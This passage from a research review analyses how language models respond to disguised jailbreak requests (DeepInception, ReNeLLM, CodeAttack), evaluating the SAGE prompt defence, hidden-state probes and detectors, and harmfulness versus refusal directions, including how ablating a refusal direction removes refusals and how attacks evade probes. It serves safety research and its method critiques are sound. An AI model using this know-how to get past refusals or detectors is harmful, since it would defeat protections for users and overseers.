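where x is the prompt, y is the correct answer and L is the loss, a number that increases as the model assigns a lower probability to y. With the usual loss, −log p, a word whose deletion reduces the probability of y from 0.9 to 0.3 scores log(0.9/0.3), or 1.10. A word whose deletion reduces it only to 0.88 scores 0.02. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a deletion that raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.9 also scores 1.10. A high score shows that a word matters to the output but not which way it pushes. *A Cross-Language Investigation into Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (2024) had already applied this measure to disguised requests, and chose it because it costs less to compute than methods based on gradients and produces similar results.

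Ding and colleagues summarise the scores in two numbers. The attention overlap ratio (AOR) is the share of the 15 highest-scoring words that also appear in the original harmful request, before anyone disguised it:

AOR = (top-15 words found in the original request) / 15

The paper gives one example, a DeepInception request given to Llama-3.1-8B. The original 11-word request asks for a strategy for hacking into a government database and stealing sensitive information. In answering mode, none of the top 15 words comes from the original request, so the AOR is 0. Most of them set the task, such as "create" and "summarize". In judging mode, seven of the 15 come from the request, namely "sensitive", "database", "stealing", "government", "hacking", "into" and "strategy", so the AOR is 7/15, or 0.47.

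The attention concentration index (ACI) measures how unevenly importance is spread over the words. It is close to 1 if a few words dominate and close to 0 if all matter about equally. These are the averages for both measures:

| Model | AOR, answering | AOR, judging | ACI, answering | ACI, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
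| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

In Gemma and Qwen, the number of top words that come from the original request rises from about two and a half to five. In Llama it rises from about three to four and a half, much less than in the printed example, where it rose from zero to seven. Llama also has the lowest detection rate of the three models and the lowest rate of unsafe answers to requests it detected. With only three models, this could easily be a coincidence.

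AOR is a rough measure of attention to harm. It can count words unrelated to harm, such as "into", which is one of the seven words in the example. Without "into", the ratio would be 0.40. AOR can also miss harmful content when a method such as ReNeLLM rewords a request, because it ignores words that were not in the original.

A chance baseline would also help. If 11 of the 100 words in a prompt come from the original request, choosing 15 words at random gives an average AOR of 0.11. The value of 0.16 for Gemma and Qwen in answering mode could be close to chance, depending on the length of the prompts. The judging instruction adds words that can also rank in the top 15, which should lower the chance level, so prompt length alone is unlikely to explain the increase in AOR.

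ACI is harder to interpret, because the paper does not state how Ding and colleagues normalised the scores. A natural formula is the sum of the squared scores:

ACI = a_1² + a_2² + … + a_n²

If each score is a word's share of the total importance, then 1/ACI is the number of equally important words that would give the same ACI. An ACI of 0.55 corresponds to 1.8 words. The largest share must then be between 0.55 and 0.74, because the sum of the squared shares cannot be larger than the largest share or smaller than its square. For example, one word with 74 per cent of the importance and 26 words with 1 per cent each would give almost exactly this ACI. In such a prompt, 14 of the top 15 words would have almost no influence, and AOR would depend mainly on tiny differences between them.

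The scaling in *PromptRobust* does not solve the problem. It subtracts the lowest score from each score and divides by the range, so the most important word always receives 1. A sum of squares would then be at least 1, but every reported ACI is below 1. Ding and colleagues must have used another scaling or another formula. Until we know which, the increases of 0.04 to 0.08 show at most that importance became somewhat more concentrated. The total importance of the words from the original request would be a better measure than AOR, because weak words would count less than strong ones.

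### Harmful words and the decision to refuse

AOR could also increase even if the model recognises a disguised request equally well in both modes. In judging mode, it labels the text harmful. Deleting "stealing" makes the text less harmful, so the probability of that label should fall, perhaps from 0.9 to 0.3, which gives the word a score of 1.10. In answering mode, the model has failed to act on the harm and is producing the response that the disguise calls for. Deleting "stealing" might change some of that response but leave its opening almost as likely as before, so the word would score close to zero even though the model had recognised what it meant.

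Harmful words matter more to an output that depends on harm, so the shift towards them may be a consequence of the verdict or refusal rather than its cause. *PromptRobust* avoided this problem by scoring every deletion against the correct answer to a classification task. Here the two modes produce different outputs, so a word's score measures its importance to a verdict or refusal in one mode and to a response to the request in the other.

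The form of the output may also matter. Words such as "create" and "summarize" determine what kind of text the model writes, so deleting them can change a long response throughout, but they affect a short verdict less. The ranking of words by their effect on the output would therefore change somewhat if we asked the model to judge anything about the request, including its grammar.

Deletion can also miss words that the model uses. If "hacking" and "stealing" are each enough to mark the request as harmful, deleting only one of them does not change the output, so both receive low scores. A model in answering mode may therefore recognize a request as harmful even when its harmful words score low.

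The printed example also raises doubt about what judging mode meant in this experiment. Two of its top 15 words are "cannot" and "assist", which Ding and colleagues describe as security instructions. They also say the example shows the effect of SAGE, a prompt that tells the model to refuse as well as to judge. If the prompt supplied the wording of a refusal, deleting part of that wording would make the refusal less likely. The same problem may affect the hidden states. When a model is about to refuse, its final state should resemble its final states for other requests it refuses, so the movement back to the harmful side would be expected.

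### A comparison that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test these explanations with prompts that differ in one respect at a time. They would need harmless requests in the same disguises, and a neutral question, such as whether the request mentions a computer, that matches the harm question in length, position and answer choices. The table shows where the hidden states should move under three explanations.

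| Explanation | Harmful request in disguise, harm question | Harmless request in disguise, harm question | Harmful request in disguise, neutral question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging harm improves recognition | Towards harmful | No movement | No movement |
| Words about harm push every prompt | Towards harmful | Towards harmful | No movement |
| Any added question weakens the disguise | Towards harmful | No movement | Towards harmful |

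The third explanation is worth testing because a disguise depends on the model following the instructions in it, and a second task might interfere with that. The model would then recognise harm better, but not because it was asked for a safety judgement. Hidden states might show a mixture of these effects, so the size of each movement would matter as well as its direction. A neutral question also changes the expected output, so the test should compare each disguised harmful request with a disguised harmless one that has the same question attached.

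The deletion measure would improve most if it used the same target in both modes. Researchers could fix a refusal opening and an ordinary opening, then measure how deleting each word changes the log odds between them. They could also compare safe and unsafe answers within answering mode. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, gave safe answers to some of the ReNeLLM requests it had labelled harmful and unsafe answers to others. If the harmful words had as much influence in the safe runs as they do in judging mode, the shift would depend on the model's decision rather than the mode. If they had little influence in the safe runs, the judging instruction would have an effect that an ordinary safe answer does not require.

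Another check is to vary whether the question comes before or after the request. If it works equally well in both places, the benefit must arise at the later positions, where the model combines information about the request. If it works only when it comes first, it probably changes how the model reads the request.

### Removing half of the SAGE prompt

The comparisons so far don't show whether judging a request is enough to make the answer safe. Ding and colleagues' test with half of the SAGE prompt is relevant here. They kept either the instruction to check for harm (the analysis module) or the instructions on how to respond (the response module), and used both CodeAttack and ReNeLLM requests. GPT-4o again rated the responses for harm from 1 to 5. The percentages in brackets are the share of responses with none of the listed refusal phrases, which Ding and colleagues count as successful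 attacks.

| Model and disguise | No defence | Analysis module only | Response module only | Full SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, ReNeLLM | 4.62 (100%) | 2.94 (88%) | 3.60 (76%) | 1.00 (0%) |
| Gemma-2-9B, CodeAttack | 4.28 (96%) | 1.16 (86%) | 3.56 (92%) | 1.00 (0%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ReNeLLM | 4.86 (100%) | 1.98 (30%) | 1.86 (30%) | 1.10 (1%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CodeAttack | 4.70 (100%) | 2.98 (86%) | 2.16 (26%) | 1.00 (0%) |
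| Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM | 4.50 (90%) | 1.30 (12%) | 2.08 (38%) | 1.00 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CodeAttack | 4.60 (100%) | 2.14 (18%) | 2.16 (32%) | 1.26 (2%) |

The instruction to judge always reduced harm but did not reliably remove it, and how much harm remained depended on both the model and how the request was disguised. With the analysis module alone, Qwen's responses to CodeAttack requests still had an average harm score of 2.98, compared with 1.00 for the full prompt. The module alone was nearly enough for Llama on ReNeLLM, where the score fell to 1.30, but on CodeAttack Llama scored 2.14.

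The two scoring methods disagree most for Gemma. Ding and colleagues write that removing the response module caused a severe failure, because the average attack success rate rose from 0 to 87 per cent. On CodeAttack requests, however, the average harm score was only 1.16, so at least 84 per cent of the responses received the lowest rating, 1. The keyword method counted 86 per cent of these responses as successful attacks because they contained no refusal phrase. At least 70 per cent of the responses were therefore harmless but counted as successful attacks. Gemma may have discussed the danger or given a harmless reply without using a stock refusal.

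Gemma's ReNeLLM responses were more harmful, at 2.94, so the response module mattered. But averaged over both disguises, its harmfulness score was 2.05 with only the analysis module and 3.58 with only the response module. The instruction to judge therefore contributed more to Gemma's safety than the instruction on how to respond. The keyword rates, 87 and 84 per cent, are too close to show this difference.

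The keyword method can also count a harmful response as a refusal. With the full prompt, only 2 per cent of Llama's CodeAttack responses lacked a refusal phrase, but the average score across all responses was 1.26. If those 2 per cent had all scored 5 and the rest had scored 1, the average would have been 1.08, so some responses with a refusal phrase must have scored above 1. The model may have refused and then produced harmful content, or the grader may have made a mistake.

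Ding and colleagues also conclude that the response module matters more for Qwen and the analysis module more for Llama. The harm scores support this, although Qwen's result depends almost entirely on CodeAttack. On ReNeLLM, Qwen's scores were similar with either module (1.98 and 1.86).

The test does not fully separate judging from acting on the judgement. A model told to refuse harmful requests must identify them, so the response module probably prompts some judging too. The full version of SAGE also does not ask the model to write out its analysis. When a response was unsafe with only the analysis module, the model may have judged the request harmful and continued anyway, judged it harmless, or not judged it at all. A stricter test would have the model state its verdict before answering and count only the unsafe answers that follow a correct verdict.

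Ding and colleagues tested whether SAGE depends on particular wording by having GPT-4o rewrite both modules in two ways without changing their meaning. The average harm scores stayed between 1.00 and 1.11, so the effect is unlikely to come from one particular phrase. The rewritten prompts still discuss harm and refusal, though, so the test doesn't show whether this subject matter alone shifts the hidden states.

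Researchers can also compare a model before and after training, which requires no added text in the prompt. In *SDGO*, Ding and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters to make rewarded outputs more likely. The training relied on the model's own ability to judge harm and needed no additional labelled data or separate judging model. They report that the model's answers became safer and more consistent with its judgements. Researchers could give the model the same disguised harmful requests and harmless requests before and after this training, without a judging instruction. If the distance between the hidden states for the two groups grew in the middle layers, training would have improved recognition. If it grew only near the end, while refusals increased, training would more likely have strengthened the connection between recognising harm and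 refusing.

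## What it takes to show that a model recognises harm

Ding and colleagues' comparisons don't show whether a model recognises a disguised request as harmful while answering it. Many papers infer that it does from a probe's ability to separate the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests. This conclusion combines three claims that need separate tests.

| Claim | Test it needs | Result that would count against it |
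|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode harm from hidden states | Train the probe on some requests and test it on others | Accuracy close to guessing |
| The decoded feature is harm and not wording | Vary harm and wording independently | The probe follows the wording when the two come apart |
| The model uses the feature | Change the feature during a run, and compare with an equally large change in an unrelated direction | The response changes no more than with the unrelated direction |

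### Decoding harm before the response begins

There is strong evidence that harmfulness can be decoded from a model's hidden states. Liu, He and colleagues studied seven Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026). They recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer and trained a small neural network on each layer to tell harmful texts from harmless ones. The prompts didn't ask the models to judge harm, so such a question cannot have produced the signal.

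In Qwen3-4B, the probe failed on the initial token vectors, succeeded after the first layer and became nearly perfect in the deeper ones. It failed at first because the last token's state contains nothing about the rest of the text until attention brings in information about the other words, which takes only one layer. A feature that a probe can read after a single layer may reflect the vocabulary of the text more than an assessment of what the user wants.

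Liu and colleagues combined the states from five to eight layers into one detector, Sentinel, which reached 99.5 per cent accuracy on one set of altered harmful prompts. They report that certain added phrases reduced refusals by 41 per cent but reduced the performance of middle-layer probes by only 6 per cent. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes flagged 91.1 per cent of a collection of disguised requests. They conclude that many disguises work because later layers fail to use a signal that is still present. However, these figures are separate totals, so they do not show that the model answered the same requests the probes had flagged.

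The signal was also less stable than the headline figures suggest. In Qwen3-4B, the early layers usually detected harm after one of the added phrases, while the final layers mostly missed it. Liu and colleagues interpret this as later layers overriding the signal, but a probe trained on plain text may fit altered text badly at that depth. Their searches for added text that would defeat a single-layer probe always succeeded, taking 13.1 steps on average. Against Sentinel, the same kind of search succeeded in up to 58 per cent of cases, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of over 94 per cent accuracy under such attacks.

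A more basic problem is that a probe could separate the training texts by topic or tone, without detecting harm in general. The 1,000 harmful texts were captions derived from sexually explicit images, and the 1,000 harmless ones were sentences that an OpenAI model wrote about the warmth and comfort of home life. Three of the main test collections also consist of prompts for image generators, which are more like the training captions than like requests for dangerous advice.

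Sentinel's results on a broader collection of toxic and neutral texts support this concern. Its accuracy was about 84 per cent for every model in the comparison, but the published precision and recall imply that about 84 per cent of the texts were toxic, so a detector that called every text harmful would have done equally well. These figures also imply that Sentinel flagged more than 90 per cent of the harmless texts. For Qwen3-4B, the AUROC was 0.60, not far above the 0.50 expected from guessing.

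*AISA* (Song, Xie and Yin, 2026) used more varied training data and tested linear probes at 15 places in each layer of a version of Llama-3.1-8B that further training had made less likely to refuse. At most of these places, the probes were at least as accurate as specialised safety classifiers had been on the same data. Accuracy varied most across the outputs of individual attention heads. The average over all heads was the lowest of the 15 results, but probes on the best heads were more accurate than those at any other place.

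AISA keeps only the 16 attention heads whose probes do best on validation data. It applies a logistic probe to each head's output at the last prompt token and averages the 16 probabilities to estimate the risk. On harmful prompts, the 16 estimates converged over the closing markers of the chat template, just before the response. They did not converge similarly on harmless prompts.

AISA, using heads from Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 91.9 per cent accuracy over 13 data sets, eight of which were not used in training. GPT-5-mini, a commercial model, averaged 92.0 per cent when it classified the prompts itself. AISA scored only 78.9 per cent on a collection that pairs forbidden questions with harmless but sensitive ones, even though its training data included examples from that collection. GPT-5-mini scored 75.6 per cent on the same collection, so some of the labels may be debatable.

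### Separating harm from wording

High accuracy is not enough to show that a probe detects harm, because harmful and harmless data sets often differ in other ways. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found that a classifier that checks only the final punctuation separates harmful requests in AdvBench from instructions in Alpaca, a common source of harmless requests, with an AUROC above 0.99. The AdvBench requests end with a full stop, while the Alpaca instructions usually do not.

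Words can do nearly as well. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, compared probes with naive Bayes, a classifier that counts words and short phrases and has no access to a language model's hidden states. In its simplest form it scores a request as

score = log [P(harmful) / P(harmless)] + sum over words w of log [p(w | harmful) / p(w | harmless)]

A word ten times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones adds log 10, or 2.3, to a request's score wherever it appears. This method was 84 to 100 per cent accurate across pairs of data sets, mostly above 95, while the probes exceeded 98 per cent. A classifier can therefore solve these data sets from wording, but this doesn't prove that the probes did so. Words such as "bomb" are also legitimate evidence of harm.

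Testing a probe on unfamiliar data is more revealing. Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the final layer's hidden state at the last token, using Alpaca for harmless requests and BeaverTailsEval for harmful ones. They tested it on one harmless and two harmful datasets not used in training. The table shows the percentage of requests classified correctly.

| Model | Familiar data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
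|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.6 | 84.6 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.2 | 81.4 | 10.5 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 99.6 | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |

A low detection rate might only mean that the cut-off no longer fits, even though harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones. The Dolly column lets us check this. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe flagged 14 per cent of harmless Dolly requests and 42 per cent of harmful AdvBench requests, so harmful requests still tended to score higher. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged 19 per cent of Dolly and only 12 per cent of AdvBench, so moving the cut-off is unlikely to fix the probe.

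The results were even worse when the harmful training data came from the ForbiddenQuestions collection, with no probe detecting more than 15.2 per cent of either harmful test set. The probes may have learned to tell questions from instructions instead, since Alpaca, like AdvBench, consists of instructions. Using an earlier layer did not solve the problem.

To separate harm from phrasing, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o rephrase these harmless versions. For AdvBench requests and Llama-3.1-8B, the shares that the probe flagged as harmful were:

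| | Original phrasing | New phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | about 99% | not tested |
| Harmless content | 79% | 4% |

Removing the harm lowered the rate by about 20 percentage points, and changing the phrasing lowered it by another 75. The full stops in AdvBench cannot explain all of this, because HarmBench requests lack them and gave similar results. However, harmful requests in the new phrasing were not tested. If the probe missed them, it would be detecting little more than style.

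The experiment shows what this probe learned, but the hidden states may contain information that the probe didn't use. Harmful content and a particular style of request always appeared together in the training data, so the probe could fit the labels using either one. Training it on both original and cleaned requests, with the correct labels, would show whether harm can still be decoded when phrasing doesn't predict the label.

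#### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, contains 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. It can help show whether a probe is responding to alarming words such as "kill" or to the user's aim. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged between 40 and 80 per cent of these prompts.

Other probes have done much better. On XSTest, which also includes unsafe prompts, AISA was 92.9 per cent accurate with Llama-3.1-8B, while a fine-tuned text classifier in the same comparison was 64.2 per cent accurate. AISA's training data included harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, which may be why it relied less on alarming words. Song and colleagues credit half of the method's success to the data. So the false alarms in Wang and colleagues' test probably came from how the probes were trained, not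 from a lack of information about harm in the hidden states.

Llorente-Saguer provides more evidence that hidden states contain information about harm. He removed the final punctuation, then fitted a direction to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca requests in each of 12 models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The direction separated HarmBench requests from harmless XSTest prompts with an average AUROC of 0.979, and from Alpaca requests with 0.961. Oddly, the XSTest prompts were slightly easier to separate, although they were designed to be the harder control. The harmful and harmless prompts still came from different collections, so differences in form may have helped to separate them. AISA's result is more convincing because both kinds of prompt came from XSTest.

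Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, and the models were 96.5 to 100 per cent accurate on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. They take this as evidence that the models understand harm and the probes fail to extract that understanding. They may be right, but they had just shown that word counts can be enough to classify the requests in data sets of this kind. Asking the models about XSTest and the cleaned requests would have tested their understanding better.

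### Reading attention from a fixed position

Disguising a request can also make a detector's score harder to interpret. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* that attention-based detectors usually read from positions that depend on the prompt. Those positions move when someone wraps the request in other text. A lower score could then mean that the model responds differently to the request, or only that the detector is reading from a different position.

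Their method, Active Attention Probing, inserts three learned vectors into the system region, the part of the chat template that comes before the user's text. For each head it adds up the attention weights from the final input token to these vectors:

z = sum over j in P of A(q, j)

where P is the set of inserted positions, q is the final input token and A(q, j) is the weight that q gives to position j. A further classifier turns the values from 20 heads into a harmfulness score between 0 and 1. Since tokens attend only backwards, the user's request cannot alter the inserted vectors' own hidden states. Any change in z must come from the final token or from the text in between.

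The text in between can still affect the reading, because a head's attention weights always add up to 1 and a longer prompt spreads them over more tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, wrapping reduced the total attention on the system region from 0.383 to 0.225. If the inserted vectors received a tenth of that attention in both cases, their weight would fall from 0.038 to 0.023 even though their share of the region had not changed. Luo and colleagues checked for this by dividing by the region's total, and their main finding about successful disguises, described below, still held.

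The experiment used 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals, each in a plain and a wrapped version, so it included the disguised harmless requests that Ding and colleagues' comparison lacked. For Llama, wrapping raised the rate of harmful responses from 5 to 27 per cent and lowered the AUROC for telling harmful from harmless goals from 0.936 to 0.803. We calculate from the reported effects that the average score difference between harmful and harmless goals shrank from about 0.65 to 0.39, almost entirely because the harmful goals scored lower.

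Some disguises therefore weaken recognition itself, at least as measured by this score. The inserted vectors are unlikely to be the cause, because other measurements gave similar results, including one that inserted no vectors and one based on the model's scores for refusal words. But an AUROC of 0.803 means that much of the distinction survived the disguise.

Disguising the harmless requests too was essential. In another test, Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful prompts and obtained AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.89. A simple character statistic, computed without a language model, scored at least 0.997 on the same comparison. When they encoded both groups, the AUROC of their harmfulness score fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, about chance, because the score had been separating encoded text from plain text rather than harmful requests from harmless ones.

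#### Which disguised requests the model answers

Luo and colleagues mainly ask whether a harmfulness score predicts which attacks succeed. Of the 100 wrapped harmful requests, 27 received a harmful response. The score's AUROC for predicting success was 0.220, which means that when each successful request was compared with each failed one, the failed request had the higher harmfulness score in 78 per cent of pairs.

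The requests that the model answered tended to look less harmful internally, which makes successful attacks harder to block. This is roughly what we would expect if a stronger harm signal made refusal more likely, but the correlation does not prove that the signal causes refusal. Obviously dangerous goals may both score higher and be refused more often for other reasons. The negative relationship did persist after Luo and colleagues accounted for each goal's plain score, its plain outcome and the type of wrapper.

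Their test of the score as a filter gives some idea of how often a model recognises harm and answers anyway. With a cut-off that flagged 5.7 per cent of harmless prompts, the filter caught 4 of the 27 successful requests and 31 of the 73 failures. A looser cut-off, which flagged 11.1 per cent of harmless prompts, caught 8 of the successful requests and 59 of the failures. On this measure, the harm in four to eight of the successful requests seems to have been detectable but did not stop the response. The rest are more likely to be cases of weak recognition, though another probe might find a signal that this one missed.

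These results don't support Liu and colleagues' explanation as a general account of why disguises work, but they are based on few successful requests. A second automatic judge counted only 14 of the 27 successful requests as harmful, although its labels gave the same AUROC of 0.220. The pattern was even stronger in a Qwen model, where only ten requests succeeded, and absent in a Mistral model. Mistral already complied with 68 per cent of the plain harmful requests, so there were few refusals left for the wrappers to overcome.

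### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

Even a probe with a perfect score on every control would not show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this when they define their method, saying that they do not claim the features are "causally used during generation". But their conclusion that later layers override the signal requires evidence of causal use.

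AISA uses the signal to estimate risk, and when the estimate is high enough, added software raises the probability of the words of a refusal. With this defence, the average harmfulness of an uncensored Mistral model's responses fell from 2.66 to 1.54 on a scale of 1 to 5. The experiment shows that the signal is accurate enough to control a filter. It doesn't show whether the model's own layers use the signal, because the added software is what acts on it.

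Song and colleagues also compared probe weights across four versions of Llama-3.1-8B, ranging from a safety-trained one to one trained on forbidden material. Many pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.265, which the researchers interpret as evidence of a shared safety awareness from the original training. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since 0.265 is three standard deviations for random vectors of 128 numbers (3/√128). But a similarity of 0.265 is still weak, equal to an angle of about 75 degrees. The versions also come from the same original model and their probes were trained on the same data, so probes for an unrelated property, such as whether a prompt is a question, might agree just as well.

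Llorente-Saguer provides direct evidence that a harm signal can be present without leading to a refusal. He tested models from which others had removed the direction that produces refusals. His harm direction detected harmful requests almost as well in these models as in the ordinary chat versions; the AUROCs differed by at most 0.003. This result counts against the idea that the probe was only detecting an approaching refusal. It also shows that a high AUROC is weak evidence that a model will refuse.

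The same study shows why it is risky to speak of a single harm direction. Llorente-Saguer fitted one direction to the largest values across all the request's tokens and another to the last prompt token. Within the same layer, the two were about 73 degrees apart on average, yet each separated harmful from harmless requests well when applied to the values the other was fitted to. Removing the last-token direction barely affected detection from the whole request. He concludes that a probe finds a direction suited to one way of reading the states, and that this direction may not be the feature the model computes with.

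Steering can show whether the harm feature influences refusals, and ablation can show whether the model relies on it. Zhao and colleagues ran steering experiments, and their detector, Latent Guard, also uses hidden states to detect harm. Other researchers have removed individual attention heads to see which ones refusals depend on.

### What "the model knows" can mean

Papers on this subject use "knows", "recognises" and "is aware" for different findings. For Ding and colleagues, a model knows that a request is harmful if it labels the request correctly when asked to judge it in a separate run. In probing studies, "knows" often means that a classifier can recover the label from the model's hidden states. This is a weak sense of the word, because a good enough classifier could recover the same label from the text of the prompt, without using the hidden states at all.

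None of these findings shows that a model has an explicit thought such as "this is dangerous" and chooses to ignore it. Song and colleagues' evidence for "intrinsic safety awareness" is that uncensored models still refuse some harmful requests, and that probes work well and have similar weights across versions of a model. One successful probe also does not show that a model knew the request was harmful in every case. In Luo and colleagues' data, the score would support that claim for a minority of the requests that Llama answered.

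Under a more useful definition, a model would "know" that a disguised request is harmful only if some internal state differed between that request and harmless requests in the same disguise. That state would also have to affect how likely the model is to refuse, and both conditions would have to hold in the run where the model answers.

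## Harmfulness and refusal as two separate representations

Much of the early work examined hidden states at the closing markers of the prompt and found a direction there that controls refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's hidden states for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and every token of the closing markers. For each combination of layer and token, they subtracted the mean harmless state from the mean harmful state to get a candidate direction. They tested all the candidates on further instructions and kept the one that best removed refusals when ablated and best produced them when added, with little effect on other behaviour.

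In all 13 models, ablating the chosen direction reduced refusals of harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Ablating it in Qwen 7B raised the share of harmful responses on HarmBench from 7 to 79 per cent. In Llama-2 7B, the share reached 80 per cent without the model's default safety instructions in the prompt, but only 23 per cent with them. Refusal in that model therefore probably doesn't depend entirely on one direction.

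The "refusal direction" is named for its effect, and what it represents is less clear. Models usually refuse the harmful instructions in such a data set and answer the harmless ones, so the difference of means could reflect harm, refusal or both. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might stand for "harm" or "danger". In one of their examples, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga after they added the direction, and gave yoga's possible dangers as the reason. The direction may have caused the model to represent yoga as harmful, or it may only have made a refusal likely, with the model then giving the kind of reason that usually follows one.

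Some later researchers assumed that the refusal direction encodes harm. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yu and colleagues, which interprets ablating the direction as making a model mistake harmful input for harmless input. But Zheng and colleagues, and Zou and colleagues in 2023, had already argued that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Zhao and colleagues tested this with harmful requests that models accepted and harmless requests that they refused.

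### Requests that the model misclassifies

Zhao and colleagues deleted the closing markers from prompts to Llama-2-Chat-7B, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B, and the models refused fewer requests. They infer that the refusal signal may not form until the model has processed the markers. But all three models still refused most requests without them, so the request's own tokens must contribute too. Some of the drop may also come from the unfamiliar format.

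To find out what each position encodes, they sorted requests into four groups: harmful and refused, harmful and accepted, harmless and refused, harmless and accepted. The first and last groups are the cases the model gets right. Their mean hidden states serve as the reference points for the cosine score, which is positive on the harmful side:

s(h) = cos(h, mean of refused harmful) − cos(h, mean of accepted harmless)

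The harmful requests the model answers and the harmless requests it refuses are the informative groups, because grouping by harm and grouping by refusal predict opposite signs for each.

| Misclassified group | Sign if states group by harm | Sign if states group by refusal | Average at last instruction token | Average at last prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | positive | negative | mostly positive | mostly negative |
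| Harmless but refused | negative | positive | mostly negative | mostly positive |

Hidden states at the last instruction token grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, and those at the last prompt token mainly by whether the model refused. The grouping by refusal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also checked two tokens just before the last instruction token and all of the closing markers. The last instruction token was the only position where, in all three models, harmful requests that the model answered grouped with other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused grouped with other harmless ones.

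The choice of requests weakens the comparison somewhat. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, which also supplied some of the accepted harmless ones, so a shared style could have made their hidden states similar. Style alone would not easily explain why the refused harmless requests no longer group with the accepted harmless ones at the last prompt token. The appendix also indicates that Zhao and colleagues selected the accepted harmful requests separately for each position. At the last instruction token, these could include requests that a model accepts only when the closing markers are missing.

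A second analysis avoids that problem by scoring the same requests at both positions in Llama 2. It averages s over all L layers:

Δ_harm = (1/L) × (sum over layers of s at the last instruction token)

Δ_refuse is the same average at the last prompt token, with the means of refused and accepted requests as reference points. Each score measures only closeness to two means, although the paper calls the scores the model's "beliefs". The two scores usually rose and fell together. But the refused harmless requests had clearly negative harm scores, and many of the accepted harmful requests had positive ones.

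Zhao and colleagues also built a detector, Latent Guard, which flags a request as harmful if Δ_harm is positive. Of the plain harmful requests that the models accepted, it flagged 93.9 per cent in Llama 2, but only 59.3 per cent in Llama 3 and 54.6 per cent in Qwen2. The two newer models therefore represented more than 40 per cent of these requests as harmless, even at the last instruction token.

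### Steering along the two directions

The harmfulness direction is the difference between the mean hidden states for harmful and harmless requests at the last instruction token. The refusal direction is the difference between the mean hidden states for refused and accepted requests at the last prompt token. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at layer 9 made the model refuse 94 per cent of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction at layer 11 made it refuse all of them. The harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals in Llama 2 and Qwen2. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a signal of harm is sometimes not enough to trigger a refusal.

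In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, or an angle of about 84 degrees. For comparison, the hidden states of refused requests had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of accepted requests had an average of −0.14. However, Llorente-Saguer's two harm directions showed that a low cosine is not strong evidence that two directions represent different things.

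Steering in answering mode also can't show whether harmfulness and refusal are separate representations, because both directions lead to refusals. A better test would use a task in which greater perceived harm and a stronger tendency to refuse should produce different replies.

### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues designed such a task by adding a judging question after the request. The procedure has four steps:

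1. Take a request, such as one asking how to kill the lights in a room, and put the words "User wants to" in front of it.
2. Add a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and tell the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
3. Add a direction to the hidden states at one layer, or subtract it.
4. Count how often the reply contains "No".

When a model responds directly to a request, perceived harm leads to a refusal. Here, perceived harm should lead the model to answer "Certainly", while a tendency to refuse should lead it to answer "No", a word typical of refusals. The table gives the predictions for each intervention and the results for Qwen2.

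| Request | Intervention | Reply if the direction represents harm | Reply if it represents refusal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly | No | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add refusal direction | Certainly | No | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless | Subtract refusal direction | No | Certainly | Tends towards "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness direction | No | Certainly | Shifts to "No" |
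| Harmful | Subtract refusal direction | No | Certainly | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

Where the reply stayed the same, a direction with no effect would have given the same result. The third row is more informative about refusal. Subtracting the refusal direction made the model more likely to call a harmless request harmful, while removing perceived harm should make it less likely to do so. The subtraction seems to have made the model more inclined to say yes to any question.

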